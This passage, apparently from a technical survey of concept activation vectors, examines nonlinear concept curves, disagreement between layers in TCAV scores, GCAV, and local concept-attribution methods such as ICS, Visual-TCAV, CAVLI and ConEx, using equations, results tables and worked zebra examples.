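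$$\sum_i\bigl(f(z_i)-w\cdot a_i-b\bigr)^2+\lambda_w\lVert w\rVert^2+\lambda_f\int f''(z)^2\,dz,$$

while keeping the mean of $f$ at 0 and its variance at 1. The last term penalises functions that bend sharply, which limits overfitting. The method then repeats the search for further functions, each uncorrelated with the earlier ones. A second regression, from each function $f_k$ to the activations, gives a direction $u_k$, and together they trace out a curve:

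$$\phi(z)=u_1f_1(z)+\dots+u_df_d(z).$$

Modell used Llama 2-7b's activations for the titles of 29,503 songs, films and books from 1950 to 2020, with half of the titles kept for testing. The activations predicted some of the functions more precisely than they predicted the year itself, and the decades were approximately separable. Moving activations along the curve changed the release years that the model gave, so position on the curve affects the model's output and doesn't merely correlate with the year.

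This suggests a version of TCAV for graded concepts. For a song from 1975, the analyst could use the direction of the curve at 1975 as the local CAV and compute the usual sensitivity. A step from 1975 to 1976 may point in quite a different direction from a step from 2010 to 2011.

Appapogu, Behrens and colleagues (2026) note in *MAxBench* that current curve-fitting methods need concepts whose values have an order, such as days or years, and can't yet handle concepts without one, such as "animals". Where the methods applied, they were competitive with the best alternatives for steering.

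### What the extra flexibility costs

A more flexible boundary can also fit chance patterns in the sample. When Crabbé and van der Schaar compared kernels on the handwritten digits, the Matérn kernel classified every training example correctly but did worse than the Gaussian kernel on held-out ones. Accuracy stopped improving at about 200 examples per set, several times the 30 that were enough for some of the 2018 tests. Bai and colleagues likewise warn that a nonlinear concept predictor needs enough data to avoid overfitting. Wenkmann and Garreau found that redrawing the examples also makes regions vary, in broadly the same way as CAVs.

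A linear classifier is often flexible enough for a small concept set. In *Probing the Probes*, ordinary linear classifiers trained on 50 images with an object and 50 without got all their training images right but averaged only 81% on held-out images across 148 kinds of object. Classifiers deliberately trained on features that accompany the object, with no images of the object itself in their concept sets, still reached 74%. A classifier with a curved boundary can also rely on such features, and probably on more of them.

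The concept density and Concept Gradient also require more computation than a pattern CAV, which takes only two averages. Each evaluation of the concept density requires a comparison with every stored example, so Crabbé and van der Schaar used at most 250 examples per set. Concept Gradient involves retraining part of a network and then computing gradients through two networks for every input.

Analysts also lose the single direction and the checks that depend on it. They can still sort pictures by concept density or by the predictor's output, but they can't compare regions by cosine similarity or add a region to an activation.

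An analyst can start by training a linear and a nonlinear classifier on the same examples and comparing them on held-out ones. If the gap is as small as the two points on ResNet-50, a CAV loses little. If it is large, the concept examples that the linear classifier gets wrong may share a feature, such as vertical stripes, and the analyst can split the concept set by that feature. *Concept Boundary Vectors* (2024) provides some support for splitting, since it found that concept vectors in an image network generally had more influence on the logits when the concept's activations were homogeneous.

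In the deckchair example, the split gives the direction (1, 0) for horizontal stripes and (−1, 0) for vertical ones. The analyst has to split the deckchairs too, because moving a vertically striped deckchair's activation towards horizontal stripes lowers its score. Each kind of stripes then has a TCAV score of 1 for the deckchairs that have it, and the analyst can still inspect both directions.

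## Comparing and combining concept directions across layers

A CAV applies only to the layer where the analyst fitted it. Two layers usually have different numbers of activations, and even when the numbers match, the 40th activation in one layer has no special connection to the 40th in the other. An analyst who tests "striped" at nine layers therefore fits nine CAVs and gets nine TCAV scores.

Most users want one answer for the whole model rather than a score for each layer. A dermatologist, for example, may want to know whether a melanoma classifier responds to rulers in the photographs. Testing a single layer takes little compute, but if the scores differ between layers, the conclusion depends on which one the analyst picked. Nicolson and colleagues reviewed papers that used CAVs in medical imaging and computer vision, and found that few had checked whether the choice of layer affected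 their results.

### What each depth contains

Kim and colleagues used the accuracy of their CAV classifiers to estimate where a network learns a concept. On held-out images, the classifiers could detect colours at every depth, but their accuracy for objects and people was higher in layers closer to the output. Because the classifiers are linear, their accuracy is only a lower bound on how well a concept could be detected from a layer's activations.

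Dorszewski, Tětková and colleagues found a similar order in four vision transformers in *From Colors to Classes* (2025). They labelled individual neurons, giving each the word that best fitted the pictures that activated it most strongly. Colours were the largest category in the first layer and had almost disappeared by the last. Textures and materials were most common in early and middle layers, while objects, plants and animals dominated the late ones. ResNet-50 showed the same general pattern.

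The disappearance of colour neurons is consistent with the 2018 result. Each neuron gets only one label, but a linear classifier can combine hundreds of neurons, which together may reveal a colour even if none of them responds mainly to colour.

CAV accuracy doesn't always rise with depth, so no single layer is best for every concept. In Nicolson and colleagues' melanoma classifier, the CAVs for dark corners and dark borders became less accurate in later layers, probably because these concepts depend on position in the image.

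### When pushes at two layers are equivalent

Let $f$ be the part of the network between an earlier layer and a later one, so that it turns the earlier activation $a$ into the later activation $f(a)$. Nicolson and colleagues call a CAV $u$ at the earlier layer and a CAV $v$ at the later layer consistent if, for every input,

$$f(a+u)=f(a)+v.$$

Adding $u$ early then has exactly the same effect on the rest of the network as adding $v$ later. They prove that, for a smooth $f$, this is possible only if

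$$f(a)=g(a)+Ma+b,$$

where $M$ is a nonzero matrix, $b$ is a constant, and $g$ is periodic, meaning that it returns to the same value whenever $a$ moves by $u$. The push then leaves $g$ unchanged and always moves the later activation by $Mu$, so $v$ has to equal $Mu$.

The push must move the later activation by the same amount for every image. A linear $f$ meets this condition. So does an $f$ that curves in other directions but is straight along $u$, because a function that doesn't vary along $u$ counts as periodic. The only other possibility is a function that varies along $u$ and repeats after exactly one step.

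Trained networks are unlikely to meet the condition because of the nonlinear steps between layers. Suppose the push adds 1 to a number that then passes through a rectified linear unit. The output rises by 1 if the number was 3, rises by 0.5 if it was −0.5, and stays at zero if it was −3. No single $v$ can match all three changes. Nicolson and colleagues show that no consistent pair exists for the sigmoid, another common nonlinear step. A network could in principle learn a periodic function, but nothing in training would make its period match a CAV fitted afterwards.

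The theorem doesn't imply that TCAV scores will contradict each other. If the early push raises the zebra logit a lot for some pictures and a little for others, the two CAVs are inconsistent, but both layers can still have a score of 1.

### How much the layers disagree

To measure inconsistency, Nicolson and colleagues pushed activations at both layers and calculated the distance between the results:

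$$\lVert f(a+u)-(f(a)+v)\rVert.$$

They scaled each push to about 1% of the average length of the activations at its layer. For comparison, they used random directions, random CAVs, and a later direction optimised to minimise the error.

The ordinary "striped" CAVs in ResNet-50 had smaller errors than the random ones, so the directions at different layers have something in common. The optimised direction had even smaller errors, but they never reached zero. Since the best single $v$ is roughly the average movement that the early push causes, the remaining error reflects how much this movement varies between pictures.

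Some TCAV scores also conflicted between layers. On Elements, the synthetic shapes dataset, "cross" had a positive influence on the class "solid red squares" at one layer and a negative one at the next. The CAV classifiers were over 93% accurate at each layer tested. The negative result is more plausible because a shape can't be both a cross and a square, but an analyst wouldn't have this kind of knowledge for most real networks.

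In the melanoma classifier, the TCAV score for "ruler" was above chance at one layer and below it at another. The two sets of CAVs differed in accuracy by less than one percentage point, so accuracy couldn't be used to decide which layer to trust.

To find out how common such conflicts are, Nicolson and colleagues checked whether the significant scores for a concept and class fell on the same side of the chance level. If $m$ of $L$ layers score above chance, the agreement is

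$$\left|\,2\left(\frac{m}{L}-\frac12\right)\right|,$$

which is 1 when all the layers are on the same side and 0 when they split evenly.

| | Elements | ImageNet (ResNet-50) |
|---|---|---|
| Combinations of concept and class | 690 | 96 |
| Mean agreement | 0.841 | 0.868 |
| Agreement of 0.5 or less | 23% | 14% |
| Even split | 5.5% | 2.1% |

These means imply that, on average, 92% of layers agreed with the majority for Elements and 93% for ImageNet. If each of eight layers were assigned a side by coin flip, the mean agreement would be about 0.27. Most results therefore don't depend on the layer, but roughly one in seven on ImageNet had a substantial split, such as six layers against two. The ImageNet test also covered only eight layers, all in the later part of the network, so it provides little evidence about agreement between early and late layers.

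### Noise or information

Some disagreement between layers is sampling noise. Wenkmann and Garreau found that the amount of noise depends on the layer, and they advise recalculating how many random examples are needed when moving to a new layer. An analyst should know how much each layer's score varies from sampling alone before calling two layers contradictory.

The choice of estimator matters too, and the end of the network provides a clean test of this. In Inception-v3 and ResNet-50, only average pooling separates the last block from the pooled layer, and averaging is linear. If a matrix $M$ describes this step, the later difference of means is $M$ times the earlier one, $u$. With $g$ now standing for the logit's gradient at the later layer, the gradient at the earlier layer is $M^\top g$, so the two sensitivities are equal:

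$$(M^\top g)\cdot u=g\cdot(Mu).$$

Difference-of-means CAVs computed from the same examples must therefore give both layers the same score. SVM weights don't carry over in this way, so SVM-based CAVs can give the two layers different scores even though nothing in the network has changed.

Aslam and colleagues measured agreement as 1 minus the absolute difference between two layers' TCAV scores, averaged over combinations of concept and class. These are their results for the last block and the pooled layer:

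| Data | Inception-v3, difference of means | Inception-v3, SVM | ResNet-50, difference of means | ResNet-50, SVM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Celebrity faces | 1.000 | 0.420 | 1.000 | 0.913 |
| Skin photographs | 1.000 | 0.708 | 1.000 | 0.762 |
| Synthetic shapes | 0.963 | 0.742 | 0.955 | 0.833 |
| Animals in ImageNet, "striped" | 1.000 | 0.942 | 1.000 | 0.950 |

The small shortfalls for the difference of means may come from redrawing the examples. The larger shortfalls for the SVM can't reflect properties of the network.

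Further back, nonlinear steps separate the layers, and agreement varies. Over the four layers before pooling in three image networks, agreement for the difference of means was above 0.75 in 38 of 48 cases. Aslam and colleagues therefore propose using the pooled layer in place of the last few layers. This needs only one dot product per CAV and saved 13 to 32% of the computation in their timings, but each CAV's score at the pooled layer can only be 0 or 1.

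The stand-in can also fail badly. For "striped" in ResNet-50, agreement with the pooled layer fell to 0.244 at the fifth block back. The scores therefore differed by 0.756 on average, so they must lie on opposite sides of 0.5 for more than half of the animal classes. Random variation is an unlikely cause, because the difference-of-means scores in this test had an average standard deviation of only 0.047 between runs. Aslam and colleagues suspect that the difference of means gives a worse direction than the SVM on ImageNet, where SVM scores usually agreed better across layers.

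Another possibility is that the CAVs at different layers represent different parts of the concept. Nicolson and colleagues generated images that pointed strongly along the "car" CAV at successive layers. The images showed box-like shapes with no recognisable car at early layers, and whole sections of cars at later ones. An early-layer score for "car" may therefore measure the network's response to boxy shapes, which is still informative but not quite the same as its response to cars.

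The chain rule helps to separate these cases. If the stripes in a photograph are made very slightly stronger, an analyst who follows the activation's actual change at each layer will calculate the same change in the logit at every layer. The results for this small change can therefore differ between layers only if at least one CAV points in a different direction from the activation's change. Measuring that change with paired pictures, as Pahde and colleagues did, would show which CAV does so.

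### One CAV for the whole network

He, Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *GCAV*, treat disagreement between layers as a defect to remove. They combine the CAVs from all the layers they test into one global CAV, in five steps:

1. They train an autoencoder for each layer, which is a pair of small networks that compress a CAV and then reconstruct it. This gives the CAVs from all layers the same length, 2,048 or 4,096 numbers depending on the network.
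2. They align the compressed CAVs by contrastive learning, which trains a further network to place matching items close together and others far apart. Compressed CAVs for the same concept at different layers count as matching, while random CAVs serve as the contrast.
3. They fuse the aligned CAVs with self-attention, a mechanism that learns how much weight to give each layer's CAV when updating the others, and average the results. The average is the global CAV.
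4. They use each layer's decoder, the half of the autoencoder that reconstructs, to turn the global CAV back into a direction at that layer.
5. They compute the ordinary TCAV score with the decoded direction.

In the second step, let $z$ be the compressed CAV for a concept at one layer, $z^+$ its match from another layer, and $z^-$ a random CAV. The main loss is

$$-\log\frac{e^{\cos(z,z^+)/\tau}}{e^{\cos(z,z^+)/\tau}+\sum_{z^-}e^{\cos(z,z^-)/\tau}},$$

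where $\tau$ controls how sharply the loss reacts to differences in similarity. It is small when $z$ is much closer to its match than to the random CAVs. A second term keeps the aligned CAV close to the original compressed one.

The fusion step has its own loss. If $s_1,\dots,s_L$ are the TCAV scores at the $L$ layers, He and colleagues minimise

$$3\operatorname{Var}(s_1,\dots,s_L)+(1-\text{cosine similarity}),$$

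where the similarity compares the decoded global CAV with the direction decoded from that layer's own aligned CAV. The first term penalises scores that vary between layers, and the second discourages the method from forgetting the concept. Because a count of signs has no useful gradient, training uses a smooth approximation to it.

They tested the method on GoogLeNet, ResNet50V2 and MobileNetV2, with three texture concepts for each of the classes "zebra", "spider web" and "honeycomb". The standard deviation of the score across layers fell in all 27 combinations. These are the results for zebras:

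| Network | Concept | Ordinary CAVs: mean, standard deviation | Global CAV: mean, standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet | Striped | 0.783, 0.185 | 0.699, 0.042 |
| GoogLeNet | Dotted | 0.463, 0.218 | 0.373, 0.019 |
| ResNet50V2 | Striped | 0.593, 0.073 | 0.597, 0.050 |
| ResNet50V2 | Dotted | 0.470, 0.063 | 0.479, 0.046 |
| MobileNetV2 | Striped | 0.601, 0.145 | 0.600, 0.017 |
| MobileNetV2 | Dotted | 0.484, 0.130 | 0.408, 0.021 |

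The other tests were much smaller and used only GoogLeNet. Heatmaps made with the global CAV concentrated more on the zebra's body and less on the sky, but He and colleagues judged this by eye.

The robustness test used "dotted" images altered so that their activations at one layer resembled those of "striped" images. At that layer, the ordinary score for zebras rose from 0.52 to 0.96, while the global CAV's score rose from 0.38 to 0.49. Averaged over all layers, the ordinary score rose from 0.46 to 0.75 and the global CAV's score from 0.37 to 0.53. The global CAV was less sensitive to the attack, but its average still rose above 0.5. These results cover only one concept, one class and one attacked layer.

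### Does less variation mean a better score?

The fall in variation isn't independent evidence of accuracy, because the training loss directly penalises variation. A method that gave every concept a score of 0.5 at every layer would have no variation. He and colleagues got a similar result when they removed the terms that preserve the concept, and the scores for "striped" zebras fell to about 0.5 across the layers.

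In the tuning experiments, the results depended heavily on the penalty weights. For "striped" zebras in GoogLeNet, scores from ordinary CAVs had a standard deviation of 0.185. The global CAV reduced this only to 0.172 with equal weights on variation and similarity, and raised it slightly, to 0.192, with weights of 1 to 3. The standard deviation fell to 0.042 only with the chosen weights of 3 to 1. The mean score also changed, from 0.84 with equal weights to 0.70 with the chosen ones. Researchers have to choose the weights themselves, and the network under study gives no reason to prefer one setting.

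The fusion step also uses gradients for the class under test. An ordinary "striped" CAV depends only on the examples and the layer's activations, but a global one is partly fitted to give the zebra class similar scores at every layer. If one layer's CAV represents something different, the penalty on differences between scores tends to remove the evidence of this from the result.

A plain average of the ordinary scores would also give one number per model, without any training, and the analyst could still look at the separate scores behind it. Across the 27 combinations, the global CAV's mean differed from this average by only about 0.05. Stability doesn't guarantee a sensible ranking either. In MobileNetV2, "zigzagged" scored higher than "striped" for zebras with ordinary CAVs (0.618 against 0.601), and the global CAV widened the gap slightly.

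A proper test would need networks whose reliance on a concept is known, such as those of Adebayo and colleagues, some of which depended on a planted feature while others did not. The test would be informative only where the ordinary scores disagree between layers, because any way of combining them will look good when they agree. Where they disagree, the global CAV would have to match the measured effect more often than the plain average or the pooled layer does. He and colleagues did not run such a test, so it is unknown whether their method corrects misleading layers or overrides accurate ones.

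## Concept explanations for single images and image regions

A TCAV score describes a class, so it gives no information about a single photograph. For a photograph of a zebra on grass, an analyst may want to know how much the concept "striped" contributed to the network's output, where in the image the network detects stripes, and whether the same stripes would have a different effect on the other side of the frame. A method that answers one of these questions may not answer the others.

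### Where a CAV has its weight

When TCAV flattens a convolutional layer's grid of $H$ rows, $W$ columns and $D$ channels, every entry of the CAV still belongs to a known row, column and channel, so the analyst can fold the CAV back into the same grid. Let $v_{ij}$ be the $D$ numbers at row $i$ and column $j$. Nicolson and colleagues define the spatial norm at that position as the length of this small vector:

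$$N_{ij}=\lVert v_{ij}\rVert.$$

The gradient at a position has almost no effect on the conceptual sensitivity when the spatial norm there is near zero. A large norm allows an effect but doesn't guarantee one, because the gradient may be small or perpendicular to $v_{ij}$. Nicolson and colleagues prefer the norm to the average of the entries because large positive and large negative entries can both raise the sensitivity but cancel out when averaged.

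Using Elements, their dataset of synthetic shapes, they built CAVs for "red" from images with red shapes only on the left or only on the right. For ImageNet photographs, where they couldn't move the objects, they greyed out either the middle or the edges. In both cases the norms were largest roughly where the concept appeared in the examples. With ordinary concept sets, the average norm over many CAVs was nearly the same everywhere.

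Individual CAVs were much patchier, and their pattern changed with the random comparison images. A bright corner in one CAV's map may therefore be noise, so the analyst should average several. The analyst can then use the averaged map to check the concept set. In the melanoma classifier, for example, a CAV for "dark corners" should have most of its weight in the corners, while the weight of one for "ruler" should be spread evenly across the image.

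### Whether position changes the effect

A network is translation invariant for a concept if its response stays the same when the concept moves within the image. To test for this, Nicolson and colleagues trained networks on a version of Elements that included classes defined partly by position, such as "striped triangles on the left". For that class, the TCAV scores were high for "stripes", "triangle" and the left-hand versions of both. The scores for the right-hand versions often didn't differ significantly from those of random CAVs. The test therefore detected the networks' dependence on position.

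This test can fail at a late layer, so earlier layers are a better choice. If only average pooling and a linear layer follow the tested layer, the logit's gradient is the same at every position, and moving a CAV's weights from the left half of the grid to the right half doesn't change the sensitivity. The test can then find a difference between left and right only if earlier layers have already encoded position in the channels.

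Nicolson and colleagues also fine-tuned a vision transformer on the same data. Its scores for left-hand and right-hand concepts differed too, though less than a ResNet-50's. They describe this result as preliminary. Spatial norms can't show this difference because of the transformer's architecture.

### Sensitivity maps

The conceptual sensitivity is a sum over all positions and channels. If the analyst multiplies the gradient and the CAV entry by entry and adds up only the channels, the result is one number per position:

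$$m_{ij}(x)=\sum_{d=1}^{D} g_{ijd}(x)\,v_{ijd},\qquad S(x)=\sum_{i,j}m_{ij}(x).$$

This is the sensitivity map, the kind that Pahde and colleagues used to compare CAVs on synthetic birds. Suppose its values for the zebra photograph add up to 2 on the animal's flank, −1.5 on the grass and −0.6 in the sky. The total is −0.1, so TCAV counts the photograph as one where "striped" lowers the zebra logit, although a push towards "striped" on the flank alone would raise it. We can't tell from the total whether the negative parts are noise or a real response to striped backgrounds.

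A sensitivity map for "striped" shows how much the class logit would change if the activations at each position moved toward the concept, but it is easily misread as a map of where the stripes are. For example, suppose a layer has three positions (flank, grass and sky) and two channels, one that responds to parallel lines and one that responds to green. The activations are (4, 0) on the flank, (1, 3) on the grass, whose blades look a little like stripes, and (0, 0) in the sky. The zebra logit is the sum over all positions of the first channel plus half the second, or 4 + 2.5 + 0 = 6.5. The CAV for "striped" is (1, −0.2) at each position.

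The gradient is (1, 0.5) everywhere, so the sensitivity is 1 × 1 − 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.9 on the flank, on the grass and in the empty sky. The map shows where adding stripes would raise the logit, which in this network is everywhere. If a network ends in pooling and a linear layer, the sensitivity map at its last convolutional block is also the same for every photograph. This probably explains why Pahde and colleagues saw positive values across the whole grid in the last layer of ResNet18.

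### How much a concept contributed

A slope also doesn't show how much of the concept the picture contains. Schrouff and colleagues combined TCAV with integrated gradients, a method that explains an output by adding up slopes along a straight path from a baseline to the actual input. For an activation $a$, a baseline activation $a'$ and a CAV $v$ of length 1, their Integrated Conceptual Sensitivity (ICS) is

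$$\mathrm{ICS}(a,a')=\bigl((a-a')\cdot v\bigr)\int_0^1\nabla h\bigl(a'+t(a-a')\bigr)\cdot v\;dt.$$

The first factor is how far the picture lies from the baseline in the concept's direction, and the second is the average slope along the path between them. Schrouff and colleagues took $h$ to be the class probability, but the formula also works for a logit.

One of their baselines removes the concept from the picture's own activation. If the concept's linear classifier has weights $w$ and offset $b$, the baseline is the nearest point on its boundary:

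$$a'=a-(w\cdot a+b)\frac{w}{\lVert w\rVert^2}.$$

The whole path then runs along $v$, and the integral of a slope along its own direction is just the total change, so

$$\mathrm{ICS}(a,a')=h(a)-h(a').$$

In the two-number network from the start, with logit $a_1a_2+a_1$ and a "striped" classifier with weights (0.8, 0.6) and threshold 2.9, the photograph at (3, 1) is only 0.1 past the boundary. Its logit is 6 and its baseline, (2.92, 0.94), has a logit of 5.66, so its ICS is 0.34. A second photograph, at (5, 3), is 2.9 past the boundary and has an ICS of 13.9. The second photograph's slope of 6.2 is less than twice the first's 3.4, but its ICS is about 40 times as large because it is much more striped.

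Schrouff and colleagues average ICS over the images in a class to get a value for the whole class. The values for different concepts don't add up to the change in the output, because CAVs overlap and a list of concepts never covers every direction in activation space. Someone who sees low values for all the listed concepts therefore can't tell whether the network used something else.

#### Blank baselines and misleading signs

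The baseline can also be a blank image, but this may not be neutral. A network that Schrouff and colleagues trained to tell vertical from horizontal bars gave a black image a 62% probability of being vertical and a white one 100%.

The sign of ICS needs care too. For the last layer of a two-class network, with a baseline where both classes are equally likely, they derive

$$\mathrm{ICS}=\cos^2\theta\,(p-0.5),$$

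where $\theta$ is the angle between the CAV and the output's weights, and $p$ is the predicted probability. The cosine is squared, so a concept that opposes the class gets a positive value whenever the network predicts the class. The picture has less of that concept than the baseline has, and the lack of it helped. A positive ICS with such a baseline is therefore no evidence that the picture contains the concept.

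The square also lowers the scores of poor CAVs. With a cosine of 0.1, ICS is at most 0.5% of probability. Schrouff and colleagues got values below 0.1% in large networks with few concept images. Enlarging the image sets with flipped and recoloured copies improved the results in most layers.

#### Tests of ICS

Schrouff and colleagues compared each concept's scores in two networks, one that has to recognise the concept and one for which it is irrelevant. On the coloured bars, with a black baseline, the median difference in ICS was between 0.33 and 0.56 in every layer, and all the intervals lay above zero. The difference in TCAV scores should have been 0.5, but the medians were at or near 0 or 1. ICS also separated relevant from irrelevant concepts on photographs of scenes with objects pasted into them.

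In a user study, 78 machine learning researchers and practitioners guessed whether a network would classify each of 40 images as a zebra. People without explanations were right 69% of the time, and those who saw class-level explanations were right 65% of the time. Adding the ICS values for each image raised accuracy to 82%. But on the images that the network got wrong, where people most need an explanation, accuracy rose only from 68% to 74%, and the difference was not significant.

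### Visual-TCAV

ICS gives an amount without a location. De Santis, Campi and colleagues (2024), in *Visual-TCAV*, produce both for convolutional networks:

1. They compute a CAV as a difference of means and average it over all positions. This pooled CAV has one number $p_k$ for each channel $k$.
2. At each position, they multiply the picture's activations by the pooled CAV, add up the channels and set negative totals to zero. The result is a concept map.
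3. They rescale the map with limits taken from the concept and comparison images, so that 1 means about as strong as in the concept examples and 0 about as weak as in the comparison images.
4. They use integrated gradients, starting from an all-zero activation, to divide the class logit among the layer's activations. In networks with more than two classes, they keep only the positive shares.
5. They add up the shares, weighted by the concept map $M$ and the rescaled positive part $\tilde p_k$ of the pooled CAV:

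$$\text{attribution}=\sum_{i,j}M_{ij}\sum_k\tilde p_k\,\mathrm{IG}_{ijk}.$$

The concept map doesn't depend on the class, but the attribution does. In one example, a network mistook an ox for a dalmatian, and "spotted" accounted for more than half of the dalmatian logit. In a network with many classes, no factor in the formula can be negative, so a concept that lowers the logit gets an attribution of zero at worst and looks the same as one with no effect.

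To test the attributions, De Santis and colleagues repeated the 2018 caption experiment with a better ground truth. They trained five networks on pictures of cucumbers, taxis and zebras, with a coloured letter tag on 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100% of the pictures. They then tested the networks on 200 pictures per class with the wrong tag. If accuracy drops sharply on these pictures, the network relies on the tag more than on the object.

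The attributions largely followed the accuracies. The "Z" tag for zebras gave the most informative result. The network trained on fully tagged pictures did not use this tag and predicted "zebra" whenever the other two tags were missing, and the attribution for "Z" was close to zero. If the attributions had merely reflected which things appear together in the training data, the one for "Z" would have been high.

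In the networks trained with tags, TCAV scores were high for both objects and tags. De Santis and colleagues attribute this to TCAV's use of only the sign of each directional derivative. The comparison may also have used a layer where a TCAV score can only be 0 or 1, which would put TCAV at a greater disadvantage than an earlier layer would.

A later version of the paper adds a test on larger networks. For 49 pairs of concept and class, the test gradually removes the part of the activations along the pooled CAV that exceeds the average for random images. Removing the top-ranked concept lowered the logit most. In ResNet50V2, the average logit during removal was 14.2 for the top concept, 18.4 for the second and 18.9 for the third. This supports the ranking of the directions, but it can't show that a direction represents the concept it is named after, because the test removes the same direction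 that the method used.

GPT-5 also judged from 360 explanations whether the object or the tag mattered more. It was right for 98% of Visual-TCAV's explanations, 72% of those from the popular heatmap method Grad-CAM, and 66% of those from integrated gradients. Visual-TCAV had an advantage because its explanations display an attribution for each concept, which the heatmaps don't.

### CAVLI

*CAVLI* (Shukla, Bharati and Turk, 2023) builds on LIME. According to the thesis *Understanding and evaluating computer vision models through the lens of counterfactuals* (2025), LIME treats the model as a black box. It divides an image into patches of similar pixels, called superpixels, and makes many copies of the image that each keep only some of the patches. It then fits a linear model to predict the network's output from which patches are visible, and each patch's coefficient is its importance.

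CAVLI fits a second linear model to the same copies, this time to predict the conceptual sensitivity. Each patch now has a coefficient $\alpha$ for the concept and a coefficient $\beta$ for the decision. Shukla and colleagues correlate the two lists over the patches and multiply by the whole picture's sensitivity:

$$\text{concept dependency score}=\operatorname{corr}(\alpha,\beta)\times S(x).$$

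The product of the correlation and the sensitivity can have a misleading sign. If the correlation is −0.5 and the sensitivity is −2, the score is +1, the same as when they are 0.5 and 2.

It is also somewhat unclear what $\alpha$ measures. Shukla and colleagues worked at the penultimate layer of three networks. If a single linear layer follows, the slope of the logit is the same for every copy, so every $\alpha$ would be zero and the correlation undefined. They reported ordinary values, so they probably used the slope of the probability, or the similarity between activation and CAV, which is how they describe the quantity in words.

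For zebras, the paper's table gives "grassland" a higher average dependency score than "stripes" in GoogLeNet (0.26 against 0.17) and ResNet-50 (0.26 against 0.23), but a lower one in the Inception network (0.21 against 0.45). The paper's text gives the opposite rankings. TCAV ranked "stripes" first in all three networks.

Shukla and colleagues treat a correlation between dependency scores and TCAV scores as validation. Across the 12 published averages for each class, the correlation is about 0.6 for zebras and 0.75 for basketball. However, TCAV isn't a ground truth, and some agreement is expected because the sensitivity is a factor in the dependency score.

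Of their tests, the one closest to having a known answer used a smile detector trained on faces selected so that smiling correlated with being female. The average score was 0.013 for smiling women, 0.004 for smiling men, 0.007 for women who weren't smiling, and 0.005 for men who weren't smiling. The order fits the bias in the training data, but without an unbiased detector for comparison, such small differences are weak evidence.

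### ConEx

In Visual-TCAV and CAVLI, the analyst chooses the concepts. *ConEx* (Elisha, Barkan and colleagues, 2026) automates this step. GPT-4o proposes visual attributes for each class, such as "yellow beak", and a segmentation model outlines them in the pictures. ConEx keeps attributes that appear in at least 15% of a class's pictures and cover enough of the object.

The CAV is the mean activation for 100 outlined regions that show the concept minus the mean activation for 100 regions that show other concepts. The network processes each region with the rest of the picture masked out at every layer, so the grass around a zebra is unlikely to affect the CAV for "striped".

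The concept map is much like Visual-TCAV's. ConEx multiplies it by the output of layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes a class score backwards through the network and divides it among the activations that produced it. Each concept's map then gets a weight,

$$w=\frac{p(x)-p(x\text{ without the concept's region})}{p(x)},$$

and the weighted maps add up to one heatmap for the class.

The weight comes from an intervention, which is an advantage over slopes, but blanking a region removes everything in it. On a zebra's flank that includes the stripes, the fur and part of the horse-like outline, so all three would get similar weights. Another problem is that the region consists of the positions where the map exceeds its own average. Unless the map is flat, some positions always do, so even a picture that barely contains the concept gets a region.

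Elisha and colleagues compared the combined heatmap with eight ordinary heatmap methods by revealing or hiding pixels in order of importance. For ResNet-50 on ImageNet, ConEx scored 59.1 for revealing (higher is better) and 8.5 for hiding (lower is better), while the best rival scored 58.0 and 9.5. In a separate test, replacing ConEx's CAVs with ones computed from whole images, as in Visual-TCAV, worsened the scores from 59.2 and 8.3 to 57.0 and 10.6, which suggests that outlining the concepts helps.

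On the FunnyBirds benchmark, which allows body parts to be removed one at a time, ConEx had the best correctness score, 0.64, and the runner-up had 0.61. This score is one half plus half the average rank correlation between the importance a method assigns to each part and the drop in the logit when that part is removed. A score of 0.64 therefore means an average correlation of only 0.28, so even ConEx often ranks the five body parts in the wrong order.

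### The same zebra under each method

The three-position layer shows how much these measures can differ on one image. We add a CAV for "grass", (−0.2, 1) at each position, and assume that the strongest concept-map value for each concept counts as 1. Visual-TCAV's lower limit sets weaker values to zero. For CAVLI, the positions are the patches and $\alpha$ is the similarity to the CAV. For ConEx, we assume that blanking a patch sets its activations to zero and that the only competing class keeps a logit of 4.

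| Method | "Striped" | "Grass" |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity map | 0.9 at all three positions | 0.3 at all three positions |
| ICS of the logit, from zero activation | 3.8 | 0.6 |
| Visual-TCAV, before rescaling to the logits | 4.0, all on the flank | 1.5, all on the grass |
| CAVLI, correlation only | 0.84 | −0.07 |
| ConEx, weighted map total | 3.3, nearly all on the flank | 0.7, all on the grass |

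Visual-TCAV is the easiest to check by hand. The line channel on the flank contributes 4 of the logit's 6.5 units, and the green channel on the grass contributes 1.5. The remaining unit comes from lines in the grass, which the maps assign to neither concept.

CAVLI gives "grass" a slightly negative value even though green raises the logit, because the most important patch is the flank, which isn't green. Its correlation measures whether a concept's patches are the most important ones in the image, so it can miss a real but secondary contribution. Visual-TCAV or ICS would be better here for detecting reliance on the background.

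### Sharp edges and convincing maps

Heatmaps look more precise than the measurements behind them. The last convolutional layers in De Santis and colleagues' tagged networks had grids of 28 × 28, 14 × 14 and 7 × 7 positions. When a 7 × 7 grid is stretched over a 224 × 224 pixel image, each cell covers 32 × 32 pixels, and smoothing turns the blocks into a contour that seems to follow the animal in the picture. The activation in a cell usually also depends on pixels well outside the area it covers.

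Earlier layers have finer grids, but De Santis and colleagues found that these layers recognised concepts such as "car" less well. CAVLI's edges follow visible outlines because the superpixel algorithm draws them from the pixels, without using the network. Showing the unsmoothed grid next to the picture would prevent most misreadings.

De Santis and colleagues knew where each tag was in the tagged pictures, so they could measure how accurately the maps located it. They reduced the true outlines to the layer's grid so that the test didn't penalise the maps for having coarse cells. The maps found the right area but not its exact extent, with an average overlap between map and tag of 0.43 for the "C" tag and 0.45 for the "T", where 1 is perfect.

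Scaling can also make a concept seem present in a picture that doesn't contain it. On pictures without the "C" tag, the average map value was 0.003 when the scaling limits came from the example sets. It rose to 0.44 when each map was stretched to its own minimum and maximum. A user who sees only the stretched maps will find a bright region in every picture, whether or not the concept is there.

Even a well-placed map shows only where the activations resemble the CAV. If a network classified zebras by the grass but still encoded stripes, the "striped" map would still cover the animal. Elisha and colleagues report that ConEx's heatmaps overlap well with outlines of objects drawn by people, but a faithful heatmap for such a network should highlight the grass and overlap poorly with the zebra's outline. A more direct check is to edit the photograph, for instance by replacing the grass with sand,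 and compare the change in the logit with the attribution.

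## Concept directions defined by text

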